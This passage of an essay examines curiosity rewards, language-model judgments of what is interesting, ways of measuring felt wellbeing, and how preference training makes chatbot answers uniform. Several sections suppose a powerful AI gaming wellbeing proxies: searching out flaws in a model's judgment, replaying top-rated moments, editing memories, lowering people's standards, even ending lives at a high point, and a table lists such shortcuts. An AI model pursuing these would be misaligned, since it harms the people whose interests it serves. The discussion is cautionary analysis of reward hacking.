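Rewarding surprise also makes the agent stop at a television showing static, because the reward is the same for things the agent has yet to learn and things nobody could learn. Suppose the screen has 10,000 dots, each randomly black or white. Even the best possible prediction gives each dot a one-half probability of being black, so every new picture earns the agent 10,000 bits of surprise, and it never has a reason to leave. Herrmann and Schmidhuber trace this "noisy TV" problem to a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber.

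Newer methods avoid this by rewarding what the agent learns from an observation. Suppose the agent starts with no idea how often a dot is white. Under a standard rule for updating, one white dot raises its estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, but after a hundred dots another one moves the estimate by only about half a percentage point. If the reward depends on how much the agent's beliefs change, watching the static soon brings almost no reward. Another method trains several predictors and rewards the agent for finding things they disagree about. The predictors stop disagreeing about the static once they have all learned that each dot has a one-half probability of being white.

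Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, built boredom into the reward itself. Their agent has a model P that predicts what will happen given the agent's action, and a model Q that has to predict the same thing without knowing the action. The reward is

R = D(P‖Q before learning) − D(P‖Q after learning)

where D measures how far Q's predictions are from P's. They compare P to a child throwing a ball and Q to a dog trying to catch it. Once the dog can anticipate the child's usual throws, those throws earn nothing, and the child has to invent new ones. Agents with this kind of boredom learned better models of their surroundings than other curious agents did.

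A practical drawback of all these methods is that they measure progress only after the agent has made the effort to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want to predict it beforehand. In slides for a related paper, *Position*, they define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it continues to engage with something. They prove in the 2026 paper that, under certain assumptions, this expectation falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. Experiments with three simple computing systems confirmed the trend.

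This resembles how people give up a hobby after a year without improvement. But it does not seem to help with the encryption device, which produces a breakthrough each time it reveals a key, so an agent that judged by recent breakthroughs would expect many more.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

An agent rewarded for its learning progress can still waste its time. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. They argue that simple formulas for interestingness consistently fail and that researchers should instead ask a language model what is interesting, because it has been trained on what people write about their interests and boredom.

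They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They added 90 boring ones, mostly repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that were too hard for the agent ever to complete. They gave GPT-3 some examples of interesting choices and a list of what the agent could already do, then used it to classify which tasks would be interesting to learn next. If GPT-3 classified a task as boring, the agent became a thousand times less likely to practise it.

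| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and GPT-3 | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI's agents did almost as well as agents that used the researchers' own list of interesting tasks. The method also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks or rewordings of them, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". A rule against exact repeats would have missed the rewordings.

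This is a real advance on the formulas, but it is a limited test of whether GPT-3 can identify what is interesting. The researchers decided which tasks were boring and showed the model examples of good choices. GPT-3 could then apply a distinction that most people would find obvious. The test didn't cover cases where people disagree, such as whether a forty-first year of walks in the same hills is boring.

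A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses a language model to invent the tasks. It finds the most similar tasks in an archive of earlier ones, then uses a model to judge whether the new one is interesting compared with them, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. The model's judgments determine both what counts as the same and what is worth doing.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that a person and an AI may learn most from different things. They also doubt that a model trained on human writing can recognise promising ideas in fields people have never explored. These are good objections if the aim is an AI that keeps improving itself, but they matter less if the aim is to give people varied lives, because then human ideas of what is interesting are the right ones to use.

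### How closely models agree with people

In *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), 63 people with some college mathematics and 12 language models rated how interesting competition mathematics problems were on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' average ratings explained between 48 and 78 percent of the variation in people's average ratings. The ratings from one half of the people explained about 72 percent of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did.

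The models were much worse at reproducing how people differed. Mishra and colleagues measured how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one group's spread of answers into another's. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. The best single model, Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points away from people, and GPT-5 was 21.2. A mixture of answers from four models was 9.1 points away, which suggests that designers could use several models to represent a range of tastes.

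The models' judgments of interest were also more closely tied to difficulty than people's were. For a typical person, how hard a problem seemed explained about 47 percent of the variation in how interesting it seemed. For the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, it explained at least 90 percent. An AI that relied on such a model to make a person's life more interesting might therefore make it harder instead.

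The most worrying result is that the models were poor at telling which of the problems they had written people would find interesting. People found many of them interesting, and after the researchers removed the invalid ones, the average ratings for the three models tested were between 59 and 63. But the best correlation between a model's judgments and people's ratings was 0.34, too weak for the researchers to rule out chance. A superintelligence planning someone's life would mostly be judging things it had invented, and its judgment might be least reliable for those.

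*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' judgements of 121 board games with people's. The games were all variants of noughts and crosses, and most were invented for research. About 20 people judged how much fun each game would be, without playing it. Models that answered immediately matched people's judgements poorly. Reasoning models usually did better, but more advanced ones were not consistently closer to people. People were split over whether some games would be fun or dull, and most models missed this. Collins and colleagues also warn that a model good at predicting what engages people could help someone design harmfully addictive games.

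People's predictions may not be a perfect standard either. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), people who invented games generally expected them to be fun, but their ratings were almost unrelated to the fun predicted by a computer model of how beginners play. The inventors may have been too fond of their own games, or the model may have left out what made the games enjoyable.

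In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) compared how people and GPT-4o judge whether photographs are interesting. Both rated nearly every picture interesting when shown one at a time. The researchers then showed them 2,500 pairs and asked which picture was more interesting. In 36 percent of the pairs, GPT-4o picked whichever picture came second, both before and after the researchers swapped the order. In the remaining pairs, it agreed with the majority of people 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement was 74 percent when at least four of the five people asked had made the same choice.

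They also told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and of different ages. On the 116 pairs where the order didn't affect any of its answers, GPT-4o made the same choice whichever person it was answering as. That is a problem for an AI meant to suit a particular woman, although it could probably learn more about her taste from what she has done and enjoyed than from her age and continent.

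The newest model in these studies was GPT-5, so current systems may do better. But the results for games show that a more capable model is not necessarily better at judging what people enjoy.

### Whether this solves the problem of definition

Designers who ask a model what is interesting rely on a definition implicit in the model instead of writing their own. They don't have to explain why a new pixel colour doesn't make a new game, because the model has learned this from people's writing. For most ordinary purposes, this is probably better than any of the formulas. But the definition depends on the model's training text, the wording of the question and the examples the designers provide, and it is harder to inspect than Schmidhuber's equation.

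This makes it harder to know how a superintelligence would exploit it. Yudkowsky could find the flaw in the compression formula by thinking about it during a talk, but the flaws in a language model's judgment may appear only when something searches for them. Suppose the model wrongly approves one dull plan in ten thousand. A person who suggests a few plans a week will rarely notice. An AI that considers a million dull plans will find about a hundred that the model approves, and if these take fewer resources than the interesting ones, it will choose one of them.

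A model's judgment of what is interesting also differs from novelty value. The studies covered judgments of individual problems, games and pictures, much as raters compare single answers, and did not cover what a life full of them would be like. OMNI comes closer to what designers need because it gives the model information about what the agent has already learned. An AI could similarly use a model to judge, from a record of the woman's last ten years, whether another evening would add anything new. Researchers could test this by giving people and models the same records and comparing their answers. The records could include some in which each day was interesting on its own but nearly identical to the day before.

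## Whether felt satisfaction can be measured well enough to aim at

Someone who thinks only feelings matter does not need to define what is interesting, because she can let an AI repeat the same evening as long as it keeps feeling good. But the AI needs a number for how good each moment feels, and so does anyone who wants to weigh felt satisfaction against variety or autonomy. Psychologists and economists have tried for decades to produce such a number, mostly by asking people.

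### Adding up moments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted to return to Bentham's idea of utility as pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, which is how much an outcome weighs in someone's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels. People can report experienced utility at the time (instant utility) or look back on it later (remembered utility). Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, argues that we should value an episode by adding up its instant utility u over time:

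U = ∫ u(t) dt

He calls a person's average instant utility over a period her objective happiness. The calculation uses her feelings at each moment, but not her opinion of the period as a whole. The hedonist's objective for an AI contains the same integral of instant utility over time, summed over everybody.

Adding up ratings requires a zero point, which ranking moments does not. An extra hour rated 4.5 improves a life if the neutral rating is 4, but makes it worse if the neutral rating is 5. Kahneman thinks there is a natural zero, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", which seems plausible.

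Adding up ratings also requires the steps on the scale to be equal. Suppose a woman rates the two hours of one evening 5 and 5, and those of another 8 and 1. The totals are 10 and 9, so the steady evening has the higher total. But if her real feeling rises with the square of her rating, the totals are 50 and 65, and the uneven evening has the higher total, even though both scales rank the hours in the same order. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that stretching the scale like this could reverse many published findings about which groups are happier.

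Repetition lowers the total only if it changes how a moment feels. Kahneman says a purely hedonic concept of instant utility would be inadequate, and that the concept must be rich enough for its role. For example, if earlier hours have made a person weary of an activity, her rating of the present hour can reflect that. An AI that prevented the weariness would also remove its effect on the total.

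### Sampling a day

Nobody can rate every moment of their life, so researchers take samples. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random times to say what they are doing and how they feel, and the researcher averages the answers. This method barely relies on memory, but the prompts are a nuisance and often miss short events. With ten prompts spread over sixteen waking hours, a twenty-minute quarrel has about a one-in-five chance of coinciding with a prompt.

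The day reconstruction method is less intrusive. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, then say how long each lasted and how they felt. The researcher weights each rating by the length of the episode. Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and others introduced the method in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). Reports from the 909 employed women in their study closely matched established results from experience sampling. The National Academies' *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) notes that such methods differ in depth, precision and how much work they require of people.

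Researchers can turn such a day into a U-index, the share of time in which the strongest feeling is negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *Steps Toward a Science of Well-Being* explains one way to compute it. For each episode, take the rating for "happy" and subtract the highest of the ratings for "tense", "depressed" and "angry". If the result is below zero, the episode counts as unpleasant. Kahneman's reason for using only the highest negative rating was that one bad feeling is enough to spoil an episode. Here is an invented day, rated from 0 to 6:

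| Episode | Hours | Happy | Tense | Depressed | Angry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast with a friend | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Journey to work | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Work | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dull evening at home | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the journey counts as unpleasant, so the U-index is 1/16, or about 6 percent. Unlike a sum, the index isn't distorted when a person rates all her feelings generously, because it depends only on which feeling is strongest. But it counts mild tension as much as panic, and it counts the dull evening as pleasant because boredom isn't one of the three negative feelings on the list. Adding "bored" would fix that for felt boredom, but the index would still miss repetition that nobody minds.

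The most common measure is much simpler. Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2011, Britain's statistics office added this question to a survey of 200,000 adults a year, along with questions about how happy and anxious they felt the day before and whether they felt the things they did were worthwhile. Psychologists also use a set of five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", which people rate from 1 to 7 each, for a total between 5 and 35.

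*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* points out that life satisfaction is only one of three components in a standard model of subjective wellbeing, but that psychologists often use it to stand for the whole. When Kahneman and his colleagues compared women in Columbus, Ohio, with women in Rennes, France, the Americans were more satisfied with their lives, but the French spent less of their time in an unpleasant state. The main argument for asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, given in *A multidimensional understanding of prosperity and well-being at country level*, is that they can take everything they care about into account when they answer. That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't make the answer a measure of feeling.

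### Remembering the peak and the end

Asking people afterwards how an experience felt is easier than sampling it, but their answers follow different rules. According to the peak-end rule, people remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose two patients rate their pain every minute from 0 to 10:

| | Pain in each minute | Total | Average of peak and end |
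|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 3, 5, 7, 8 | 23 | 8 |
| Procedure B | 3, 5, 7, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 | 38 | 5 |

B contains all the pain of A plus four more painful minutes, so it is worse by Kahneman's sum but better by the peak-end rule. Averaging over each procedure's own length also wrongly favors B, with 5.75 for A and 4.75 for B. To compare averages, we have to use the same period for both. If each patient feels no pain for the rest of the hour, the hourly average is 0.38 for A and 0.63 for B.

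*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) showed that people base their choices on such memories. Participants held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. When they had to repeat one trial, about two thirds chose the longer one.

Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in hospital patients. Their 1996 study covered 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that many people then had with little or no sedation, and 133 having kidney stones broken up with shock waves. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain throughout the procedure, which lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. How bad they later remembered it being depended on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it lasted.

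Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether a milder ending would improve patients' memory of the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The added time was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Staff opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only at the final stage, so they couldn't treat the groups differently earlier.

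Patients in the extended group rated their final minutes at 1.7 for pain, against 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards they rated the total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9. Their average pain was also slightly lower, at 3.5 against 3.7. Based on the correlation in the study, that would explain only about 0.15 of the half-point difference in remembered discomfort, so the ending itself probably explains most of it.

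Still, the effect was small, and the peak-end rule is only an approximation. Average pain correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, more strongly than pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the last minutes (0.33). The procedure's length correlated at only 0.10, so the evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence that they judge by the peak and the end. Over the next five years, about 53 percent of the extended group and 48 percent of the others returned for another colonoscopy. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' histories and test results.

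A hospital could reasonably use this method if it persuades people to have examinations that might save their lives. An AI that maximised remembered satisfaction could use much more harmful methods. In a 2001 study by Ed Diener and colleagues, people rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly as better than the same life with some extra, mildly pleasant years. An AI that aimed to maximise these ratings might decide to end people's lives at a high point.

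Kahneman liked the example of a man who said that a scratch at the end of a recorded symphony had ruined the whole experience. It had ruined only his memory of it, since he had already enjoyed the first half hour. This seems right about pleasure, and the people who chose the longer spell in cold water would probably admit they had made a mistake. But someone who cares how her life's story turns out isn't necessarily mistaken. She may agree that her early happiness was real and still think a life that improves is better than one that declines.

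Kahneman came to doubt that people want the experienced happiness he had worked to measure. In a 2018 interview, he said most people care more about being satisfied with the story of their lives, and he described experienced happiness as "an asset that I think is important but most people aren't interested in". This is a reason to doubt that an AI maximising the sum of feelings over time would give most people what they want, though it doesn't show that the sum measures feelings badly.

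### Predicting feelings, and noticing them

People are often wrong about how they will feel. According to Kahneman and Sugden (2005), this is because they underestimate how far they will adapt to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. In one study by the psychologists Timothy Wilson, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, young academics expected that failing to get a permanent post would make them much less happy for years, but academics who had failed to get one were about as happy as those who had succeeded.

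People also mispredict boredom. In a 1990 study, Itamar Simonson let students choose snacks for three weekly classes. Students who chose all three in advance picked more variety than those who chose one each week. The advance choosers seem to have imagined eating the snacks one after another, although a week was long enough for their favourite to become appealing again. So an AI that follows people's plans for their next thousand evenings may provide more variety than they would enjoy. Their plans could still reflect a wish for variety itself, which the experiment didn't measure.

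The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that people can misjudge even how they feel now. He compares this to living with a whining refrigerator. After a while you don't notice the noise, until it stops and the silence is a relief. Similarly, someone may have been tense for months and realise it only on the second day of a holiday. Moods are diffuse and easy to overlook, unlike a stubbed toe, and the more constant they are, the less they draw attention.

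The relief people feel when unnoticed tension lifts suggests that something unpleasant was there all along. This counts against a hedonist who replies that tension you don't notice can't be making your life much worse. It isn't proof, since a change from neutral to pleasant could produce the same relief, and researchers have nothing better than people's reports to check those reports against. If Haybron is right, asking people more often would not remove the error, because they would give the same mistaken answer each time.

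Adaptation also makes reports of satisfaction hard to interpret. Researchers gave handheld computers to patients on kidney dialysis and to healthy people, and asked about their mood many times over a week. The patients reported moods about as good as those of the healthy people, who had expected them to be much worse. Either the patients had adapted, or they had started to use the scale differently, with a lower standard for a "good" day than before.

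If the patients really had adapted, their mood ratings were accurate, but patients and healthy people still agree that it is much better to be healthy. Part of what people value about health is being able to do things, and mood ratings can miss that. A woman whose AI makes all her decisions may likewise adapt until her mood is as good as before. Her ratings would then accurately reflect her mood but not her loss of autonomy.

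People also use scales differently. One person's 7 may be another's 9, and an AI that divides resources between them by their ratings will treat the person who gives higher ratings as happier. To correct for this, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and two colleagues (2023) asked about 3,350 online participants questions that should have the same answer for everybody, and used the differences in their answers to estimate how each person uses a scale. They found substantial differences in scale use, and adjusting for them changed some results. This is a promising way to correct for stable differences between people, but it would not reveal the tension that Haybron's holidaymaker fails to notice.

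### Wanting and liking

Like reports, choices can be an unreliable measure of felt satisfaction. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate systems in the brain, and either can occur with little of the other.

Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips at sugar as often as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions, but showed no sign of liking it more.

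Robinson and Berridge use this to explain addiction. Repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. The mice in *Wireheading Done Right* that stimulate their own brains until they starve may also be driven by intense wanting with little pleasure, so their behaviour is weaker evidence for lasting bliss than it looks.

Lip-licking is only a sign of feeling, and a rat can't tell us whether it is enjoying the sugar. People also mostly like what they want, so what they order in a restaurant is a reasonable guide to what they will enjoy. But a powerful AI could look for cases where people want something they don't like. If its score depends on how often the woman chooses the next episode, an episode that ends on a cliffhanger raises the score as much as one she enjoys, and a cliffhanger may be easier to write. This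 difference between wanting and liking is the difference between decision utility and experienced utility, and a mechanism in the brain helps to explain it.

### Weighing 136 aspects of wellbeing

Looking for one number may be a mistake. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot tried to list everything that matters to people and work out how much each counts. They compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from works of philosophy, psychology and economics and from their own ideas. Of these, 113 concerned a person's own life, such as health, and 23 concerned society, such as equality of opportunity.

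In December 2011 they surveyed Americans online, and based their main results on the 4,608 who took at least eight minutes. Each person saw thirty choices between two options, which differed in two to six randomly chosen aspects of life over the next four years. One option might be "much higher" on financial security and the other "much higher" on fun. People said which they preferred and how strongly. Some choices concerned only their own lives, and others were votes on a policy for the whole nation.

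From these answers the economists estimated a weight for each aspect. If wⱼ is the level of aspect j and u is utility, a small change in a person's life is worth approximately

Δu ≈ Σ (∂u/∂wⱼ) × Δwⱼ

The weight ∂u/∂wⱼ is how much a little more of that aspect adds. A weight of 0.46 means that switching an aspect from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other moved people's answers by 46 percent of the scale on average. The five highest weights in personal choices went to the overall wellbeing of oneself and one's family, the family's happiness, one's health, being a good person who lives by one's values, and the quality of family relationships. These are some of the results, with ranks out of the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of choice:

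| Aspect | Personal weight | Rank | Policy weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of you and your family | 0.46 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Many options, and freedom to choose among them | 0.32 | 9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 | 11 | 0.18 | 53 |
| Your sense of control over your life | 0.27 | 28 | 0.24 | 20 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 | 39 | 0.23 | 24 |
| The amount of pleasure in your life | 0.20 | 73 | 0.19 | 43 |
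| How interesting and free of boredom your life is | 0.13 | 93 | 0.03 | 103 |
| New things, adventure and excitement | 0.12 | 94 | 0.13 | 86 |

People gave more weight to having options than to feeling happy. This is a problem for hedonists, though some people may have wanted options for the sake of happiness. They gave very little weight to variety and freedom from boredom. That supports Hanson's doubt that most people care much about novelty, but it doesn't show that they would accept a life without it, because the weights measure how much people who already have some variety value a little more.

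An AI that treated the weights as fixed would miss this. As a toy example, let a person's utility be contentment times novelty, with both at 5. A little more of either is worth the same to her, so the index weights them equally and is their sum, 10. If the AI raises contentment to 11 and cuts novelty to 0, the index rises to 11 while her utility falls from 25 to 0. The economists warn about such large changes. If people prefer balanced lives to lopsided ones, a fall in the index means that a person is worse off, but a large rise doesn't guarantee that she is better off. We can therefore use the index to rule out some bad plans, but not to confirm that the drastic changes a superintelligence might propose are improvements.

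The list also has gaps. The economists drew only on English-language sources and could not tell whether they had missed anything. Their respondents gave social status and power over others slightly negative weights, although people often behave as if they want both, so the answers may describe what people would like to want. Some aspects overlap and could be counted twice, and the main results pool everybody's answers as if they all had the same tastes. An AI that deceives people for their own good would score worse on "freedom from being lied to, deceived, or betrayed", which ranked 23rd in personal choices and 5th in policy votes. But no aspect covers living one day again and again, or having one's mind altered to enjoy it, probably because nobody writing about wellbeing surveys had needed to ask about these things.

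Three of the four have continued the work with Kristen Cooper. In *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2024) review what economists must assume to draw conclusions from people's ratings. They encourage researchers to use such data creatively, but think governments will need more data and a better understanding of it before relying on it for policy.

### Reading feelings from brains and language

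Measures that don't depend on filling in a scale might avoid some of these problems. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program on brain scans of healthy volunteers receiving heat on the arm. The program could then distinguish painful heat from harmless warmth in more than nine cases out of ten, including in people whose scans were not used in training. In 2022, Oscar Kjell and colleagues asked people to describe their life satisfaction in their own words and used a language model to predict their scores on a standard scale. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.85, close to the reliability of such scales.

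These methods could help people who can't fill in a questionnaire, such as patients who can't speak, and they could track feelings without interrupting anyone. They might also reduce the effect of careless answers. But researchers train and test them mainly against what people report, so they reproduce any error that people share. If most tense people say that they are calm, a program trained on their answers will learn to classify tension as calm. Pain from heat is also an unusually easy case, because the experimenter can change the heat by a set amount and check whether the scanner's reading changes with it. Nobody can adjust contentment that way.

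### Guiding a government and guiding a superintelligence

For a government, imperfect measures are often good enough. A transport minister who learns that long journeys to work are the worst part of most people's day has a good reason to shorten them, even if the ratings are off by a point. The day reconstruction method and the U-index suit such decisions well, and questions about life satisfaction and freedom would catch some of what they miss. Governments could still cheat by choosing convenient questions or weights, as the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have warned, and people could shade their answers to influence policy. But a minister has no way to rewire the respondents. A superintelligence might, and each measure would then have a cheap way to a high score:

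| Measure | How a powerful AI could raise it |
|---|---|
| Sum of momentary feeling | Repeat the best-rated moment |
| U-index | Keep happiness just above the worst feeling |
| Remembered satisfaction | Stage a good peak and ending, or edit memories |
| Life satisfaction | Lower people's standards |
| Weighted list of aspects | Trade away anything with a low weight |
| Brain or language measure | Produce the pattern or the words without the feeling |

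Goodhart's law suggests that any proxy will fail once it becomes a target, but different measures fail in different ways. An AI could not fool a perfect meter of momentary feeling, so it would have to make people feel wonderful to get a high score. A hedonist would be satisfied with that, but for everyone else the endless replay would still be a problem, because the meter would be measuring the wrong thing. No such meter exists, and Haybron's argument suggests that it would be hard to recognise one.

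The U-index, by contrast, is crude but has a best possible value of zero, reached when nobody spends any time in an unpleasant state. After that, the AI gains nothing by making people happier, so it has no incentive to fill the universe with bliss. It still wouldn't be safe, since the easiest way to reach zero and stay there may be to dull everyone's capacity for bad feelings, including boredom.

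It would probably be safer to give the AI these measures as evidence of what people want, as in an assistance game, than to make them its target. An AI whose goal is to find out whether the woman is content learns nothing from a 9 it caused her to write down, so it has no reason to tamper with her answer. But it would still need normative assumptions like those Armstrong and Mindermann describe to decide how far to trust her answer when she is tense without noticing or has adapted to a loss she would resent if she saw it clearly.

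## What AI systems pick up from human judgments

An AI that learns from human judgments can learn only what those judgments reveal. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge one answer at a time, so their ratings can't show whether they would tire of the hundredth similar answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how this affects the variety of real systems' answers and the feelings of their users.

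### Judging one answer at a time

Suppose raters compare two bedtime stories, one about a lighthouse keeper and one about a dragon, and 55 percent prefer the one about the lighthouse keeper. A father who asks a chatbot for a story every evening still doesn't want that one a hundred times in a row. Each rater read the story only once, so the ratings would have been the same even if people loved hearing it every night. Ten thousand more raters would make the 55 percent figure more precise, but their ratings wouldn't show whether people tire of the story.

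Training can turn this slight preference into near-uniformity. Under the usual formula for reward models, a 55 percent preference corresponds to a difference of 0.2 between the two scores. Developers typically train the language model to get a high score r, minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If π₀(y) is the probability that the pretrained model gives answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best the trained model can do is to give y with probability proportional to

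π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

If the pretrained model generated the two stories equally often, the trained model generates the one about the lighthouse keeper 88 percent of the time when β is 0.1 and 98 percent of the time when β is 0.05.

Developers could avoid this by letting the score depend on what the person has already heard. Raters who see a whole conversation can mark down a story that appears in it twice, and a reward model can learn from that. But they can't tell that the father heard a story yesterday unless they see yesterday's conversation too.

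### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are when a request has many good answers. They took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It then scored the similarity of each pair of answers, with 1 as the maximum. They report 25 of the models in detail. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

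Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave the same answer: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DARPA, the American military's research agency, helped fund the study.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) argues that random pairs are too easy a comparison. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen will have little in common whoever writes them. The paper instead compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one calling time a river and one calling it a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8.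 In the original study, 61 percent of pairs answering the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but the answers are still more alike than that alone explains.

The effect is easy to see in the metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90 percent of 2,150 answers from the original study's models, and in 81 percent of 750 answers from a mostly newer group. The problem persisted in the newer group, where similarity within each model was still about 0.8.

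Neither study shows that models are more repetitive than people, because neither asked people the same questions. Comparing time to a river is one of the oldest metaphors, and most people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a few human answers online, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Even with a human comparison, these results would bear only indirectly on boredom. If a thousand people each ask once for a metaphor about time and all get a river, human writing may become more uniform, but nobody has read the same answer twice. The father who opens a new conversation every evening is closer to the case the researchers measured, since a chatbot without memory has no access to the stories it told him before. If he stays in one conversation, the chatbot's input includes its earlier stories, but the similarity scores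 don't show whether it would avoid repeating them.

### Raters' taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the sameness to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to take in. If raters do this with text, the score they give an answer is roughly

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y)

where u(y) is how well the answer does its job. The pretrained model's probability π₀(y) stands in for how typical the answer is, and α is how much extra credit raters give for that.

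They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. Each pair answered the same prompt, and raters had marked both answers as equally correct. The more typical answer still tended to get a higher rating for overall helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one pretrained model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

When several answers are equally good, training on such scores makes the model give each one with probability proportional to π₀(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Take three equally good bedtime stories. The middle column below has γ at 3, and the last has γ at 6, which is what α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 would give:

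| | Pretrained model | γ = 3 | γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse keeper | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Dragon | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Lost kitten | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Chance of the same story two evenings running | 38% | 64% | 91% |

Raters' slight preference for the typical story can therefore nearly eliminate the others. But removing that preference would not be enough to give the father what he wants. Raters with no bias would leave the model as it was after pretraining, and he would still hear the previous evening's story more than a third of the time, because unbiased ratings don't train the model to take into account which story it told the night before.

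The estimate of α may also be too high, because the more typical of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organised, and raters may prefer it for that reason. The result still shows that typical answers get better ratings than their correctness alone would explain, which is enough to push a model towards sameness whatever the raters' reasons are.

### Getting the variety back

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several answers at once, with the probability of each. A user might ask for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, rather than for one joke. Asked directly to name an American state, models kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers asked for states with probabilities, the probabilities roughly matched how often each state's name appears in a large body of training text.

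In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as answers to a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety. Human evaluation scores rose by about 26 percent. More capable models benefited more.

Most of the method's benefit may come from asking for a list of answers, not from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for as many answers as possible. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 93 percent with the plain request and 87 percent when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 94 percent against 92.

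Schaeffer and colleagues had some success by changing the wording of the prompt. In one version, they told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés and is known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled. Nobody rated the quality of the metaphors, so some of the new ones may have been startling but not good.

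These results partly support Barnett's view that language models learn what people value. Models that nearly always produce "river" by default can produce other metaphors when asked, so the father gets variety only if he knows how to ask for it. A company could add the request to its own instructions so that he doesn't have to. That would vary the answers, but the system still couldn't track which ones he has already had unless it also kept a record of past evenings.

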